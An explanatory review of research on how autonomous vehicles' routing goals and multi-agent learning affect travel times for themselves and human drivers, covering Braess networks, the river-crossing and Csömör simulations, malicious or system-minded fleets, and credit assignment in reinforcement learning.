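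The AVs in this study act first, to minimise total delay, and the human drivers respond. The study proves that total delay stays the same until the share of AVs reaches one threshold, falls between that threshold and a second one, and stays at its minimum above the second. In the numerical example, the thresholds are about 60 and 70 per cent. The first is the share of drivers who stay in their lane when everybody is human, and the second is the share who stay in their lane when total delay is at its minimum. As on the river crossing, AVs reduce delay only after they have replaced all the people who were already making the helpful choice, and at this ramp that is most drivers.

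The percentages count only the through vehicles in one lane, so they aren't shares of all the traffic on the motorway. Wang and colleagues fitted their delay formulas to 415 simulated traffic situations in SUMO and tested them on 320 others, all with freely moving traffic. They warn that the formulas may not fit a ramp with long queues.

They also replace the identical drivers with a mixture of people and AVs whose route choices take others' delay into account to different degrees. Total delay then falls in several steps as the AV share rises, with flat stretches between them. In one comparison, the improvement starts at about 75 per cent AVs and ends at about 80, while with identical drivers and identical AVs it runs from 65 to 70. Under these conditions, a city that raised its AV share from 30 to 50 per cent would see no improvement and could wrongly conclude that the AVs were badly routed.

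### When do the first AVs help, and when do they do harm?

On a network with shared roads, AVs that leave one route can lead human drivers to switch to another route that neither group should be using. Yi and Wei give conditions under which total travel time falls, stays the same or rises.

If no route has more human drivers after some vehicles become AVs than it had before, total travel time can't have risen, and it has fallen if the traffic on any road has changed. This condition always holds on parallel roads, and on several sets of parallel roads joined end to end. On the river crossing, for example, A never has more than its original 755 human drivers, and B never has more than its original 245.

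AVs have no effect, whatever their share, if every route takes the same time when empty and all the travel-time functions have the same exponent. If the travel time on a route with traffic q is k × qⁿ + b, an extra vehicle adds (n + 1) × k × qⁿ + b to the total. The congestion part is n + 1 times as large as in a driver's own travel time, and the fixed part b is the same for all routes, so human drivers and AVs that minimize total travel time rank the routes in the same order. The user equilibrium is therefore already the optimum. This suggests that AVs can reduce travel times more where the choice is between a short route that clogs and a long one that doesn't, as on the river crossing, than where it is between streets of similar length.

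Total travel time can rise if AVs move to a route that nobody used before. When travel times increase linearly with traffic and the automated share is small, it rises if the extra minutes an AV spends on the new route exceed the total time its departure saves human drivers. Its departure usually saves them time because they have more room.

Yi and Wei illustrate this on Braess's network with a direct bypass from start to finish. One unit of traffic makes the trip, and the times can be read as minutes. In the first version, the bypass takes 11 + 7q minutes when q units of traffic use it. The average trip falls from 12.6 minutes with only human drivers to 11.8 with only AVs, but it doesn't change over some ranges of the automated share.

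In the second version, the bypass takes 18.3 + q minutes, and no human driver uses it because the other routes take 13.892 minutes. The first AVs use it because each adds 18.3 minutes to total travel time there, compared with 18.8 on the best of the other routes. If the human drivers kept to their routes, each AV that moved to the bypass would save them a combined 4.9 minutes and lengthen its own passenger's trip by 4.4.

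But human drivers respond to the free space by switching to the route over Braess's link, which uses both of the roads that clog. That route's share of the traffic rises from 44.1 to 45.1 per cent. As a result, human drivers save slightly less than 4.4 minutes per AV, not quite enough to offset the AV's own loss. The average trip therefore gets longer as the automated share grows from zero, and it peaks at 13.905 minutes with between 4.5 and 5.8 per cent AVs. By about 6.3 per cent, the average trip is shorter than it was with no AVs.

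The increase is less than 0.1 per cent, too small for drivers to notice. The example mainly shows how the routing rule can fail when few vehicles follow it. At the optimum for this network, the average trip takes about 13.0 minutes and nobody uses the bypass. The marginal-cost rule would lead to this optimum if every vehicle followed it, but it sends the first AVs onto the bypass.

### Larger losses

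On other networks, the same mechanism can cause a serious loss. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) studies road tolls, but its results also apply to mixed traffic because its drivers choose routes as AVs and human drivers do. A driver who values money and time equally and pays a toll equal to the marginal cost chooses routes exactly as a system-minded AV does. A driver who doesn't care about tolls behaves like a human driver in the mixed equilibrium.

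Their example is again a Braess network with a bypass. Two units of traffic make the trip. Each of the two short roads takes q minutes when q units use it, each of the two long roads takes 1 minute, the link takes no time, and the bypass always takes 3 minutes. Without AVs, one unit uses each outer route, so every trip takes 2 minutes and total travel time is 4.

Now half of the vehicles become system-minded AVs. For an AV, an outer route counts as 3 minutes: one for the long road, one for the short road and one for the delay it causes on the short road. The bypass also counts as 3, so the AVs can equally well take it. If they do, human drivers fill the space left on the short roads by driving both of them, over the link. Both short roads are then as full as before. The human drivers still take 2 minutes but the AVs now take 3, so total travel time rises by 25 per cent, to 5, and nobody benefits.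 At these exact numbers, the old pattern is also an equilibrium. If the bypass takes 2.99 minutes, the bad pattern is the only equilibrium.

Brown and Marden also study tolls that depend only on a road's own travel-time function and traffic, not on the rest of the network. They prove that if drivers differ enough in how they respond to tolls, every such scheme that lowers the worst-case price of anarchy must raise total travel time on some network. Some schemes are safe on parallel roads, meaning they never raise total travel time there, and all of these are variants of the marginal-cost toll. For AVs, this means that a rule based on one road at a time can't be safe on every network. An operator who knows the whole network and predicts how drivers will react is not bound by the result.

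Parallel roads lose this protection when AVs can't use all of them, for example because the operator hasn't mapped some of the streets. Suppose half of the traffic on three parallel roads is AVs. The first road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, the second always takes 59 minutes, and the third always takes 30 minutes but is closed to AVs. If each AV minimizes its own travel time, the AVs take the first road, the human drivers take the third, and everyone travels for 30 minutes.

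If the AVs are system-minded, they count the first road as 60 minutes, 30 for their own trip and 30 for the delay they cause others. They therefore switch to the second road, where the trip takes them 59 minutes. Human drivers from the third road then move to the first until it takes 30 minutes again. The human drivers save no time, and the average travel time rises by almost half.

Hill and Brown, in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, show how much system-minded AVs can increase total travel time on series-parallel networks where AVs have access to only some of the routes. If the travel-time functions are polynomials of degree at most d and a fraction s of the vehicles are system-minded AVs, total travel time is at most 1 + d × s times its value at the user equilibrium. For shares up to one half, some network reaches this limit. With half of the traffic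 automated, total travel time can rise by 50 per cent for straight-line functions and triple for functions of degree 4, the usual exponent in the BPR formula. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) finds that the worst case comes at an even split between altruistic and selfish traffic, and that the possible harm is larger than the price of anarchy.

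Hill and Brown also propose a rule for designers who don't know how many AVs there will be, in which the AVs count only a fraction of the marginal cost when they choose routes. A small fraction limits the harm that AVs can do while they share the road, but it also limits what they can achieve once every vehicle is automated. The two worst cases are equal at a fraction of about 0.29 for straight-line functions, where neither exceeds 15 per cent. For functions of degree 4, the fraction is about 0.22 and the worst cases are 43 per cent. These limits are for the worst possible networks, and an ordinary city may be far below them.

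The outlook is much better if AVs and human drivers can use the same roads. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) proves that system-minded traffic then never increases total travel time on a network that has no part resembling Braess's. Travel time may stay the same, since the river crossing meets both conditions and shows no effect below a 24.5 per cent share. Real street networks are full of cross streets that could act like Braess's link, so the theorem doesn't settle the matter for a city, but it can help planners find where problems might arise.

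### How strictly do human drivers respond?

The flat stretches at low automated shares depend on human drivers who switch routes to save a single second. Even a narrow indifference band removes the flat stretch on the river crossing.

Suppose that no one switches routes to save less than one minute, and that traffic starts at the user equilibrium. Then 32 drivers, again drawn from both routes in proportion to their traffic, become system-minded AVs. About 24 of them switch from A to B, which cuts the trip on A to 15.7 minutes and lengthens the trip on B to 16.7. The human drivers on B could save at most a minute by switching, so they stay. An automated share of 3 per cent has cut the average trip from 16.4 minutes to 16.0, whereas the exact theory predicts no change below 24.5 per cent.

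Personal tastes have a similar effect, because drivers who like B refill only part of the space that AVs leave on A. The thresholds therefore describe perfectly attentive drivers who care only about time. With real drivers, AVs would probably start to change travel times at smaller shares. An operator with less benign goals could also exploit drivers' inertia, which it can't do when every driver responds at once.

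## Who gains and who loses under different routing goals?

When human drivers have personal tastes, even a few AVs can change travel times, and who benefits depends on the AVs' goal. Each of two experiments varies only that goal. At the river crossing, one operator calculates the best routes for all of its AVs, while in the town of Csömör, 377 AVs learn their routes separately. The goal of shortening trips for everyone worked at the river crossing but failed badly in Csömör.

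### What an AV can aim for

Jamróz and colleagues classify goals by how the operator treats its own AVs and the human drivers. For each group, the operator can try to shorten trips, try to lengthen them or ignore the effect on them, which gives nine combinations. The study drops the three in which the operator would deliberately harm its own vehicles and the one in which it would ignore both groups, since it would then be routing at random.

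For the other five, the operator picks the split between the two routes that makes this sum as small as possible:

w₁ × (total AV travel time) + w₂ × (total human travel time)

Akman and colleagues use "altruistic" and "social" for different goals at the river crossing and in Csömör. At the river crossing, "altruistic" means humans-first and "social" means system-minded. In Csömör, "altruistic" means system-minded and "social" means a mixture. Yi and Wei use "altruistic" in the Csömör sense.

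| Goal | What the AVs try to achieve | Name at the river crossing (w₁, w₂) | Name in Csömör |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually selfish | Each AV's own trip is short | – | Selfish |
| Fleet-selfish | AV trips are short in total | Selfish (1, 0) | – |
| System-minded | All trips are short in total | Social (1, 1) | Altruistic |
| Humans-first | Human trips are short | Altruistic (0, 1) | – |
| Malicious | Human trips are long | Malicious (0, −1) | Malicious |
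| Own time plus harm to humans | AV trips are short and human trips long | Disruptive (1, −9) | Competitive |
| Own time plus AV average | Own trip and AV trips are short | – | Collaborative |
| Own time plus everyone's average | Own trip and all trips are short | – | Social |

Jamróz and colleagues suggest motives for the goals that seem odd for a company. A fleet that carries non-perishable goods could put human drivers first because its own travel time hardly matters. A malicious operator might want to push other cars out of a district so that it can control the roads there later. The disruptive operator has the same aim but limits how much it will delay its own vehicles. The limit is high. With weights of 1 and −9, it will accept up to nine minutes of extra travel time for its own vehicles to delay human drivers by one minute.

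### The river crossing, goal by goal

Before the mutation, trips average 15.2 minutes overall, 14.0 on route A and 17.5 on route B, and about 67 per cent of drivers take A. The table shows where traffic settles afterwards, calculated from the study's travel-time functions and the logit formula with β = 5. The simulated averages move in the same directions as the calculated ones. Individually selfish AVs are not part of the study but are a useful comparison. All values are in minutes.

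| Goal | AVs, 10% share | Humans, 10% share | AVs, 25% share | Humans, 25% share | AVs, 50% share | Humans, 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually selfish | 14.3 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| Fleet-selfish | 14.3 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| System-minded | 18.0 | 14.6 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Humans-first | 18.0 | 14.6 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 21.8 | 10.2 |

At a share of 10 per cent, the routing goals lead to only two strategies. Selfish AVs of both kinds all take A, and AVs programmed to reduce other people's travel times all take B. When the AVs take A, they save almost a minute each, and the human drivers lose about 14 seconds. When they take B, they lose nearly three minutes each, and the human drivers save about half a minute.

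The results of the different routing goals diverge as the fleet grows. System-minded AVs cut the average trip to its minimum of 14.8 minutes at a share of about a quarter. In the exact theory they need 40 per cent, because nobody takes B out of preference. Once the minimum is reached, additional system-minded AVs take A, so the average time lost per AV falls. Their average trip becomes shorter than the old 15.2 minutes only at a share of about 80 per cent. Jamróz and colleagues likewise found that human drivers and AVs both gained from system-minded routing only when the fleet was very large.

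Humans-first AVs keep going to B. At an AV share of 50 per cent, human drivers cross in 10.2 minutes and the AVs take more than twice as long. The average for all vehicles is 16.0 minutes, longer than before there were any AVs. This operator accepts any delay to its passengers for a small gain to human drivers, which is wasteful once half of the travellers are its passengers.

### The tipping point for a fleet-selfish operator

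Small fleets gain at the expense of human drivers because some drivers choose a slower route they prefer, which lets AVs save time by taking the faster one. Route A is 3.5 minutes faster than route B, but a third of drivers take B because they like it. An AV is not routed by this preference, so when it replaces one of these drivers, it takes A and saves its passenger 3.5 minutes. The switch adds about 18 minutes to the combined travel time of the others on A and cuts about 5 minutes from the combined time of those on B. Until some of the other drivers move from A to B, they together lose almost four times as much time as the passenger gains.

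A fleet-selfish operator counts only the delay to its own vehicles. With 100 AVs on A, each one delays the rest of the fleet by 2.7 minutes in total. Moving one to B would lengthen its trip by 3.0 minutes, so the operator keeps them all on A. In a larger fleet, each AV on A delays the others by more in total, so the operator starts sending some to B. With 200 AVs, it sends a quarter of them there.

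Human drivers neither gain nor lose when the operator sends 67 per cent of its vehicles to A, the same proportion as the people they replaced. Both roads then carry exactly as many cars as before the mutation, and everybody's average travel time returns to 15.2 minutes. A smaller fleet sends a larger proportion to A, which makes A more crowded than before, so human drivers' travel times rise and exceed those of the AVs. A larger fleet sends a smaller proportion to A, and the human drivers, most of whom are on A, gain more than the fleet does.

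Jamróz and colleagues put this tipping point at around 25 per cent AVs. The logit formula gives about 28 per cent. The simulated drivers also learn and experiment, so the two figures need not agree exactly.

The simulated tipping point is close to the exact theory's 24.5 per cent threshold only by coincidence. Changing the drivers' tastes would move the tipping point but not the threshold, which applies to drivers who care only about time. The results also differ below 25 per cent, where the simulated fleets do most of their harm to human drivers and the exact theory predicts no effect.

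Above the tipping point, the fleet gains little. At a share of 50 per cent, its trips take about as long as the average trip did before the fleet was introduced. Jamróz and colleagues write in one passage that large selfish fleets end up slower than the drivers they replaced and in another that they end up faster, an understandable inconsistency when the difference is a few seconds.

Individually selfish AVs have no tipping point. Each takes A as long as A is faster, regardless of the delay it causes other AVs. At a share of 50 per cent, A is almost as slow as B, and every trip takes over 16 minutes, longer than it took the human drivers the AVs replaced. Those drivers' preferences had kept some cars off A, which incidentally benefited the city, and the AVs remove that benefit. A single operator with a large enough fleet would be better for other road users here.

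### Tastes and traffic levels

Jamróz and colleagues repeated the fleet-selfish experiment with values of β from 0.01 to 1,000. When β is small, human drivers nearly always take the faster route, so both routes take about the same time and the operator has nothing to exploit. Both groups gained in these cases, consistent with the exact theory.

When β is large, drivers choose almost at random. Half take A, which needs only 10 minutes, while B needs almost 21. If 200 of the 1,000 drivers become fleet-selfish AVs, they all take A and cross in 12.2 minutes, more than three minutes below the old average. The remaining human drivers lose less than three seconds. The study's simulations showed the same pattern. So AVs gain most where people choose worst, but their gain need not slow other drivers much. With random drivers, A carries fewer cars than it would at the system optimum, so the first AVs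 to take it reduce the city's average travel time.

The amount of traffic matters as much as tastes do. The study varies it from 250 to 2,600 vehicles:

- In light traffic, fleet-selfish AVs gain and human drivers lose, and the human loss grows with the share. With 250 vehicles, the average trip takes 7.2 minutes. If 100 of them become AVs, the AVs need 6.0 minutes and the human drivers 7.3. There is no tipping point, because A would be the best route even for all 250 vehicles.
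- In very heavy traffic, it hardly matters who chooses the routes. With 2,600 vehicles, A takes about 46 minutes and B about 47, and even the best possible split would cut the average by less than half a per cent.

For the range in between, the study's figure caption and text contradict each other on whether AVs or human drivers do better. According to the caption, human drivers do better, but the calculation with 1,000 vehicles supports this only beyond the tipping point.

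These results suggest that AV fleets will slow human drivers mainly at quiet times of day, when a delay matters least to them. The added time is small, a tenth of a minute on a seven-minute trip.

### Malicious fleets and oscillating traffic

At first, a malicious operator sends every AV to A, as selfish AVs would, because most human drivers are there and this delays them the most. With a small fleet, traffic settles in this state, and the AVs even have short trips.

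When a malicious operator controls a large fleet, traffic doesn't settle. Suppose 500 AVs have been on A for a long time and the 500 human drivers have adapted, with about half on each route. All trips take around 16.4 minutes. If the operator sends its whole fleet to B, the trip there jumps to 28 minutes, while the trip on A drops to 6. The average human trip rises to 17.1 minutes, so the operator makes the switch. Over the next days, human drivers move from B to A. When enough of them have moved, the operator sends the fleet back to A, and the cycle repeats. According to the formulas, switching becomes worthwhile for the operator when AVs make up a little under 50 per cent of vehicles.

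When malicious or disruptive fleets made up a large share of traffic, Jamróz and colleagues observed such oscillations and longer travel times for all vehicles. The operator benefits because human drivers learn slowly. They change route only after several days of slow trips, whereas the operator reacts by the next day. It also forecasts human choices perfectly, which no real company could do, so a real malicious fleet would probably time its switches less well.

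On the day of the switch, the attack puts all 500 AVs in the 28-minute queue on B, but only half of the human drivers. An operator could still have a reason to try it, because it may attract more passengers. In the experiment where people may change between driving and riding in an AV, they consider changing if they expect to save more than one minute, and an expected saving of ten minutes gives them a 50 per cent chance of changing on any given day. Malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the largest share of travellers across a range of settings, followed by fleet-selfish routing, then system-minded routing close behind, and humans-first routing last.

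Presumably a fleet that makes driving unpleasant gives drivers a reason to join it, while a humans-first fleet gives them a reason to keep driving. The study concludes that an operator seeking market share might prefer the harmful strategies. This conclusion rests on a model of switching described as simplified, which leaves out the possibility that passengers leave the city, complain or call the police. A fleet-selfish operator whose service offered nothing beyond its travel time ended up with about 20 per cent of travellers. That share is below the tipping point, so its AVs were faster than the old average and the human drivers were slower.

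### Efficiency and equality

Jamróz and colleagues describe the whole system with two numbers. The optimality gap is the average travel time minus the lowest possible average, which is 14.8 minutes. The equity gap is the standard deviation of all travel times on one day, so it is zero if every trip takes equally long. With two routes, A and B, it equals the difference between their travel times multiplied by the square root of (share on A × share on B).

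| State of the river crossing | Optimality gap (minutes) | Equity gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 1.6 | 0 |
| Human drivers with tastes (β = 5) | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% fleet-selfish AVs | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% fleet-selfish AVs | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 25% or more system-minded AVs | 0 | 3.3 |
| 50% humans-first AVs | 1.2 | 6.2 |

In the first five rows of the table, a lower average travel time comes with a wider gap between drivers. Lowering the average requires some people to take B while A is faster, and the gap grows as more people do so. A small selfish fleet makes travel slightly slower and slightly more equal. Humans-first routing at a high automated share does badly on both average travel time and equality, as the study also found.

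The equity gap has two weaknesses as a measure of fairness. It doesn't distinguish a driver who takes B because the road is pretty from an AV passenger whom the operator sends there. It also covers a single day, so it can't show whether the same people lose every morning. For example, the gap is 3.3 minutes with either 250 or 500 system-minded AVs, which the simulated operator assigns to the routes at random each day. With 500, about 40 per cent of them take A, so over a month every passenger gets a similar mix of short and long trips. With 250, practically all of them take B every day, so their passengers lose more than three minutes a morning and only other people benefit.

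Jamróz and colleagues ran the main experiment ten times for selected shares, and the differences before and after the mutation were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The larger doubt is whether results from two separate roads and a perfectly informed operator apply to a town. Jamróz and colleagues argue that a fleet able to exploit two routes will find even more opportunities on a complicated network with less predictable traffic. But when Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested four leading MARL algorithms on real street networks in *URB*, the trained AVs rarely outperformed the human drivers.

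### Csömör: 377 AVs that learn separately

The 1,200 vehicles in Csömör leave within one hour, most of them around the half-hour mark, and travel from two origins to two destinations. Each of the four origin-destination pairs has three routes, which share some junctions. Once the human drivers have settled on their routes, 377 of the vehicles, or 31 per cent, become AVs.

Each AV has its own neural network and trains it only on its own experience. After every trip it receives a score, which it learns to make as small as possible:

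r = φ₁ × T_own + φ₂ × T_group + φ₃ × T_other + φ₄ × T_all

T_own is the AV's own travel time. The other three terms are average travel times for AVs (T_group), human drivers (T_other) and all vehicles (T_all), counting only vehicles that leave within five minutes of the AV. The weights φ₁ to φ₄ define the routing goal.

The table compares the last 100 days of the experiment, when both groups had adapted to each other, with the last 100 days before the mutation. A plus sign means shorter trips.

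| Goal (name in the study) | φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | AVs | Human drivers | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually selfish (selfish) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +4.6% | −0.7% | +1.0% |
| Own time plus AV average (collaborative) | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | +4.3% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| Own time plus everyone's average (social) | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | +4.2% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| Own time plus harm to humans (competitive) | 2, 0, −1, 0 | +4.6% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
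| System-minded (altruistic) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −23.1% | +0.3% | −7.1% |
| Malicious (malicious) | 0, 0, −1, 0 | −36.3% | −5.4% | −15.1% |

The first four rows are almost the same. AVs whose score includes their own time crowd onto the best routes. Some human drivers give up their preferred route, and a few more of them end up on the worst one. Human drivers as a group lose about one minute for every three that the AVs save, so total travel time in the town falls slightly.

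These effects are small in absolute terms. On empty roads, the twelve routes take between 0.7 and 3.2 minutes. Even if congestion doubled the longest travel time, a loss of 0.7 per cent would be less than three seconds. Akman and colleagues averaged three runs of each case, too few to rank four goals that differ by a few tenths of a per cent.

The effect on human drivers varied with their origin and destination, and the differences between trips were larger than those between the averages. In the malicious case, human drivers on some origin-destination pairs lost time, while others were unaffected or even gained time. For a resident, where the trip starts may matter more than which goal the AVs have.

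The AVs' advantage also depends on how the simulated human drivers choose routes. If the model measures time in minutes, as the study's list of routes does, a driver choosing between two routes a full minute apart takes the faster one only 55 to 69 per cent of the time. If drivers picked the faster route more reliably, the AVs would have less to gain.

### Why did the goal of helping everyone make traffic worse?

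System-minded AVs made the average trip in Csömör 7.1 per cent longer, although they were rewarded only for shortening it. Their own trips became 23.1 per cent longer, while those of human drivers became only 0.3 per cent shorter.

The most likely explanation is how the AVs are scored. About 200 vehicles leave in an average ten-minute window. Suppose an AV finds a route that saves its own passenger 30 seconds and the other vehicles a combined 30 seconds. An individually selfish AV's score improves by 30 seconds, while a system-minded AV's score, which is the average, improves by only 60/200, or 0.3 seconds. Many other vehicles change routes on the same day, and their combined effect on the average can easily be larger than that. The system-minded AV's score therefore depends almost entirely on other vehicles' choices, which makes it hard for the AV to tell whether its own choice was good.

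Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It fits the training results for the system-minded AVs, whose networks learned to predict their scores accurately and steadily, although the scores themselves improved less steadily than under any other goal. If a score hardly depends on the AV's route, a network can predict it well without learning which route is better. Random exploration can't explain why these AVs settled on slow routes. At first they almost always chose at random, but the probability of a random choice shrank by 0.2 per cent a day and was practically zero by the end.

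The same arithmetic explains why the first four rows of the table look alike. The "social" score gives half its weight to everyone's average travel time, but a single AV can barely change that average, so in practice it responds to its own travel time. A single "competitive" AV can likewise barely slow human drivers, so it also responds to its own travel time. The operator at the river crossing avoids this problem because it calculates how every split affects the total before sending out any vehicles.

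The standard remedy is a difference reward, which *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines as the whole system's performance minus its performance without the agent. Any choice that raises an agent's difference reward also improves the whole system, and the subtraction removes most of the noise from other agents. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2026) added a similar term to the reward of selfish AVs in *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima*, and the AVs then found good routes sooner.

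Equilibrium theory provides a competing explanation. In Brown and Marden's example with the bypass, system-minded AVs follow their rule perfectly and still lose time without helping anyone. The Csömör results look much the same. Akman and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right, though they interpret the unsteady scores as a sign that the goal was hard to achieve in their setting. Repeating the run with difference rewards would help to decide. If well-informed AVs still made the average worse, the network would be the cause. Until then, the result is fairly good evidence against teaching system-minded routing through a shared average, but poor evidence against system-minded routing itself.

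### Harm that costs the attacker more

Malicious AVs in Csömör lengthened human trips by 5.4 per cent, but their own trips became 36.3 per cent longer. Their score is also an average that one AV can barely influence, so part of their loss may come from the same poor learning. They did learn to use the longest route more than other AVs did on one of the four pairs. That route has priority over the other two at some junctions, including the one just before the destination, so a stream of cars on it can hold up drivers on the shorter routes. This tactic is impossible at the river crossing, where the two roads never meet. The harm to human drivers grew once they could respond to the AVs, so learning did not protect them.

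Malicious AVs fared better in other simulated cities. In the *RouteRL* experiments, Akman and colleagues simulated a Cologne network with 100 drivers, 40 of whom became malicious AVs. The AVs arrived faster, while the human drivers' trips took longer. The AVs used algorithms designed for teams with a shared score, and each vehicle had more effect on traffic because the network was small. Either could explain the difference from Csömör.

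The same experiments include a Manhattan network, where AVs arrived before human drivers under every goal the researchers tried. Their lead was smaller at an AV share of 20 per cent than at 12.5 per cent, just as the advantage of selfish fleets at the river crossing shrank as the fleets grew. But this lead doesn't mean that either group travels faster than everyone did before the AVs came.

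## What happens when many vehicles learn their routes at the same time?

The operator at the river crossing can calculate its routes, but on real street maps the AVs have to learn theirs by trial and error. Learning at the same time causes problems even when each AV is rewarded only for keeping its own trip short. In a test with just 22 vehicles and two routes, ten learning AVs usually made traffic slower than it had been with human drivers alone, and most of the algorithms still hadn't found the best routes after 8,000 simulated days.

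### Why learning together is harder than learning alone

Trial and error works well when the same choice keeps giving the same result. If route A takes about 14 minutes every morning and route B about 17, an AV that tries both a few times will learn that A is faster. Machine-learning researchers call such a problem stationary. A single AV among a thousand drivers with settled routes faces a nearly stationary problem. With hundreds of AVs, the time on each route depends on what the other AVs choose, and their choices keep changing as they learn. This makes the problem non-stationary, so what an AV learned last month may no longer be true.

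Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 drivers at the river crossing become AVs. The other 600 stick to their habits, with about 403 on A and 197 on B. The AVs know nothing at first and choose at random:

- With 200 AVs on each route, A takes 12.3 minutes and B takes 18.7. Every AV finds that A is more than six minutes faster.
- If all 400 act on this, A takes 17.9 minutes and B takes 15.9, so B now looks better.
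- If all 400 then move to B, A takes 8.2 minutes and B takes 23.4, and A looks better by 15 minutes.

Traffic would be in equilibrium with 352 AVs on A and 48 on B, when both routes take 16.4 minutes. An AV that only compares yesterday's travel times can't tell which group to join, because the comparison gives all 400 AVs the same answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey, describes the same difficulty for learned driving, where each agent's learning changes the environment of all the others, which makes convergence hard and can cause oscillations.

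If drivers switch roads one at a time, and only when it saves them time, the switching must end in an equilibrium. This guarantee can fail when several drivers move at once. The proof uses the sum t(1) + t(2) + … + t(q) for each road, where t(k) is the travel time with k cars on the road and q is the present number of cars, and adds these sums over all the roads. When one driver moves from road A to road B, this total loses t_A(q_A) and gains t_B(q_B + 1), so it changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. Every switch that saves the driver time therefore lowers the total. Since there are only finitely many ways to spread the cars, the switching has to stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

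The proof fails if two drivers switch to road B on the same morning. Each expects a travel time of t_B(q_B + 1) but gets t_B(q_B + 2), which may be longer than their travel time on the road they left. The proof also assumes that the travel time on a road depends only on the cars on that road, which isn't true where two roads meet at a junction.

Learning algorithms dampen the swings by changing their estimates a little at a time and making some choices at random, so the AVs don't all switch on the same day. However, small steps slow the learning, and random choices disturb the other learners. Suppose each AV tries its less-preferred route one day in ten. For any given AV, the others all keep to their usual routes on 81 per cent of days in a group of three, 66 per cent in a group of five and 39 per cent in a group of ten. An AV in the largest group usually can't tell whether a slow trip came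 from its own choice or from another AV's experiment.

Trying every combination of routes is impractical when there are many AVs. Ten AVs with two routes each have 1,024 possible combinations, so each could be tried about eight times in 8,000 days. But in the Ingolstadt simulations, 40 per cent of the 1,035 vehicles are AVs with four routes each, and the number of combinations has 250 digits.

### Learning alone and learning as a team

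These experiments use two types of algorithm. Under independent learning, each AV learns only from its own trips and treats all the other AVs as part of the environment. Under centralised training, a computer uses information about all the AVs while they learn, and afterwards each AV chooses its own route based on what it can observe.

| Algorithm | Family | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| IQL (independent Q-learning) | Independent | Each AV estimates the reward of every route and usually takes the best one. With a neural network it is often called IDQN. |
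| IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) | Independent | Each AV makes routes that did better than expected a little more likely, with a cap on the size of each change. |
| ISAC (independent soft actor-critic) | Independent | Each AV adjusts its route probabilities and gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. |
| MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) | Centralised | The same capped changes as IPPO, but a shared estimate of the expected reward guides all the AVs. |
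| MASAC (multi-agent SAC) | Centralised | The soft actor-critic method with a shared estimate of this kind. |
| VDN (value decomposition networks) | Centralised | The team's score is treated as the sum of one value per AV. |
| QMIX | Centralised | A neural network combines the AVs' values into the team's score, and a higher value for one AV can never lower that score. |

Team algorithms help estimate how much each vehicle contributed to a good day's travel times, but their simplifying assumptions fit traffic badly. When two AVs choose between two identical routes, each might need 20 minutes if they share a route and 10 if they split up. VDN has to represent their total time, 40 or 20 minutes, as the sum of one number for the first AV's route and another for the second's. The closest it can get is 30 minutes for every combination, which gives no basis for preferring any of them.

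QMIX can do better because it can assign the highest value to the first AV taking route A and the second taking route B. However, it must then value the reverse assignment, which is just as good, no higher than both AVs sharing a route. Both algorithms have an easier task when the AVs leave one after another, because the second AV can observe the first one's choice and take the other route. The information AVs have before they leave may therefore matter as much as the algorithm.

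Centralised training also needs data from every AV. Psarou and colleagues point out that this raises a privacy problem, since the data include where people are going.

### Ten learners on two routes

Psarou and colleagues deliberately keep their main test small, with 22 vehicles travelling between the same two points. Route 0 is slightly shorter than route 1, but its drivers have to give way to cars from route 1 at a junction. When everybody takes route 0, nobody has to wait at the junction. With human drivers only, the average trip takes 53.1 seconds.

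The right of way creates a second, worse equilibrium. If nearly everybody is on route 1, a driver who tries route 0 has to wait for a gap in the stream of cars and gains nothing by switching. All 22 drivers could save time by switching together, but none can alone. The best overall pattern here is also the best for each driver, whereas at the river crossing some drivers have to accept a slower trip to reach the optimum. If selfish AVs miss the best pattern here, the cause is how they learn, not a conflict of interests.

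A single AV learning among 21 human drivers finds route 0, because the others keep to their routes and it is comparing two fixed travel times. With ten AVs, most of the algorithms fail to settle on route 0 within 8,000 days, and with IQL the average trip takes about 68 seconds, 29 per cent longer than before. Problems begin with three to five AVs, or 14 to 23 per cent of the vehicles. Psarou writes that some algorithms in the tests never found the optimum and others needed the equivalent of several years of commuting to find it.

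The layout of the junction may explain this. When the AVs start by choosing routes at random, about five cars take route 1, and each of these can hold up several cars on route 0. The AVs on route 0 then record long waits, while those on route 1 record none. Some AVs respond by switching to route 1, which makes the waits on route 0 even longer.

The human drivers start out knowing more than the AVs. Drivers who begin with the free-flow times in mind, as in the river-crossing study, would favour the shorter route from the first day. The AVs take over ten drivers' trips without their knowledge of the roads. An AV that copied the old driver's route would keep everyone at 53 seconds. Part of the failure therefore comes from making the AVs learn from scratch, which no operator has to do.

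A follow-up study on the same network, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), reports travel times separately for AVs and human drivers. After training, selfish AVs averaged 62 to 66 seconds, depending on the algorithm. UCB, a simple method without a neural network that adds a bonus to rarely tried routes, did no better than the other two algorithms. Human drivers averaged 64 to 70 seconds, and were about six seconds slower than the AVs when the AVs used IDQN. Human trip times also varied far more, as expected if some drivers meet the stream of priority cars and others don't.

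With an added reward term for the delay that an AV causes, the AVs needed only 57 to 59 seconds and the human drivers 51 to 52. So these algorithms can learn the task, but they failed at it with the most obvious reward, the AV's own travel time.

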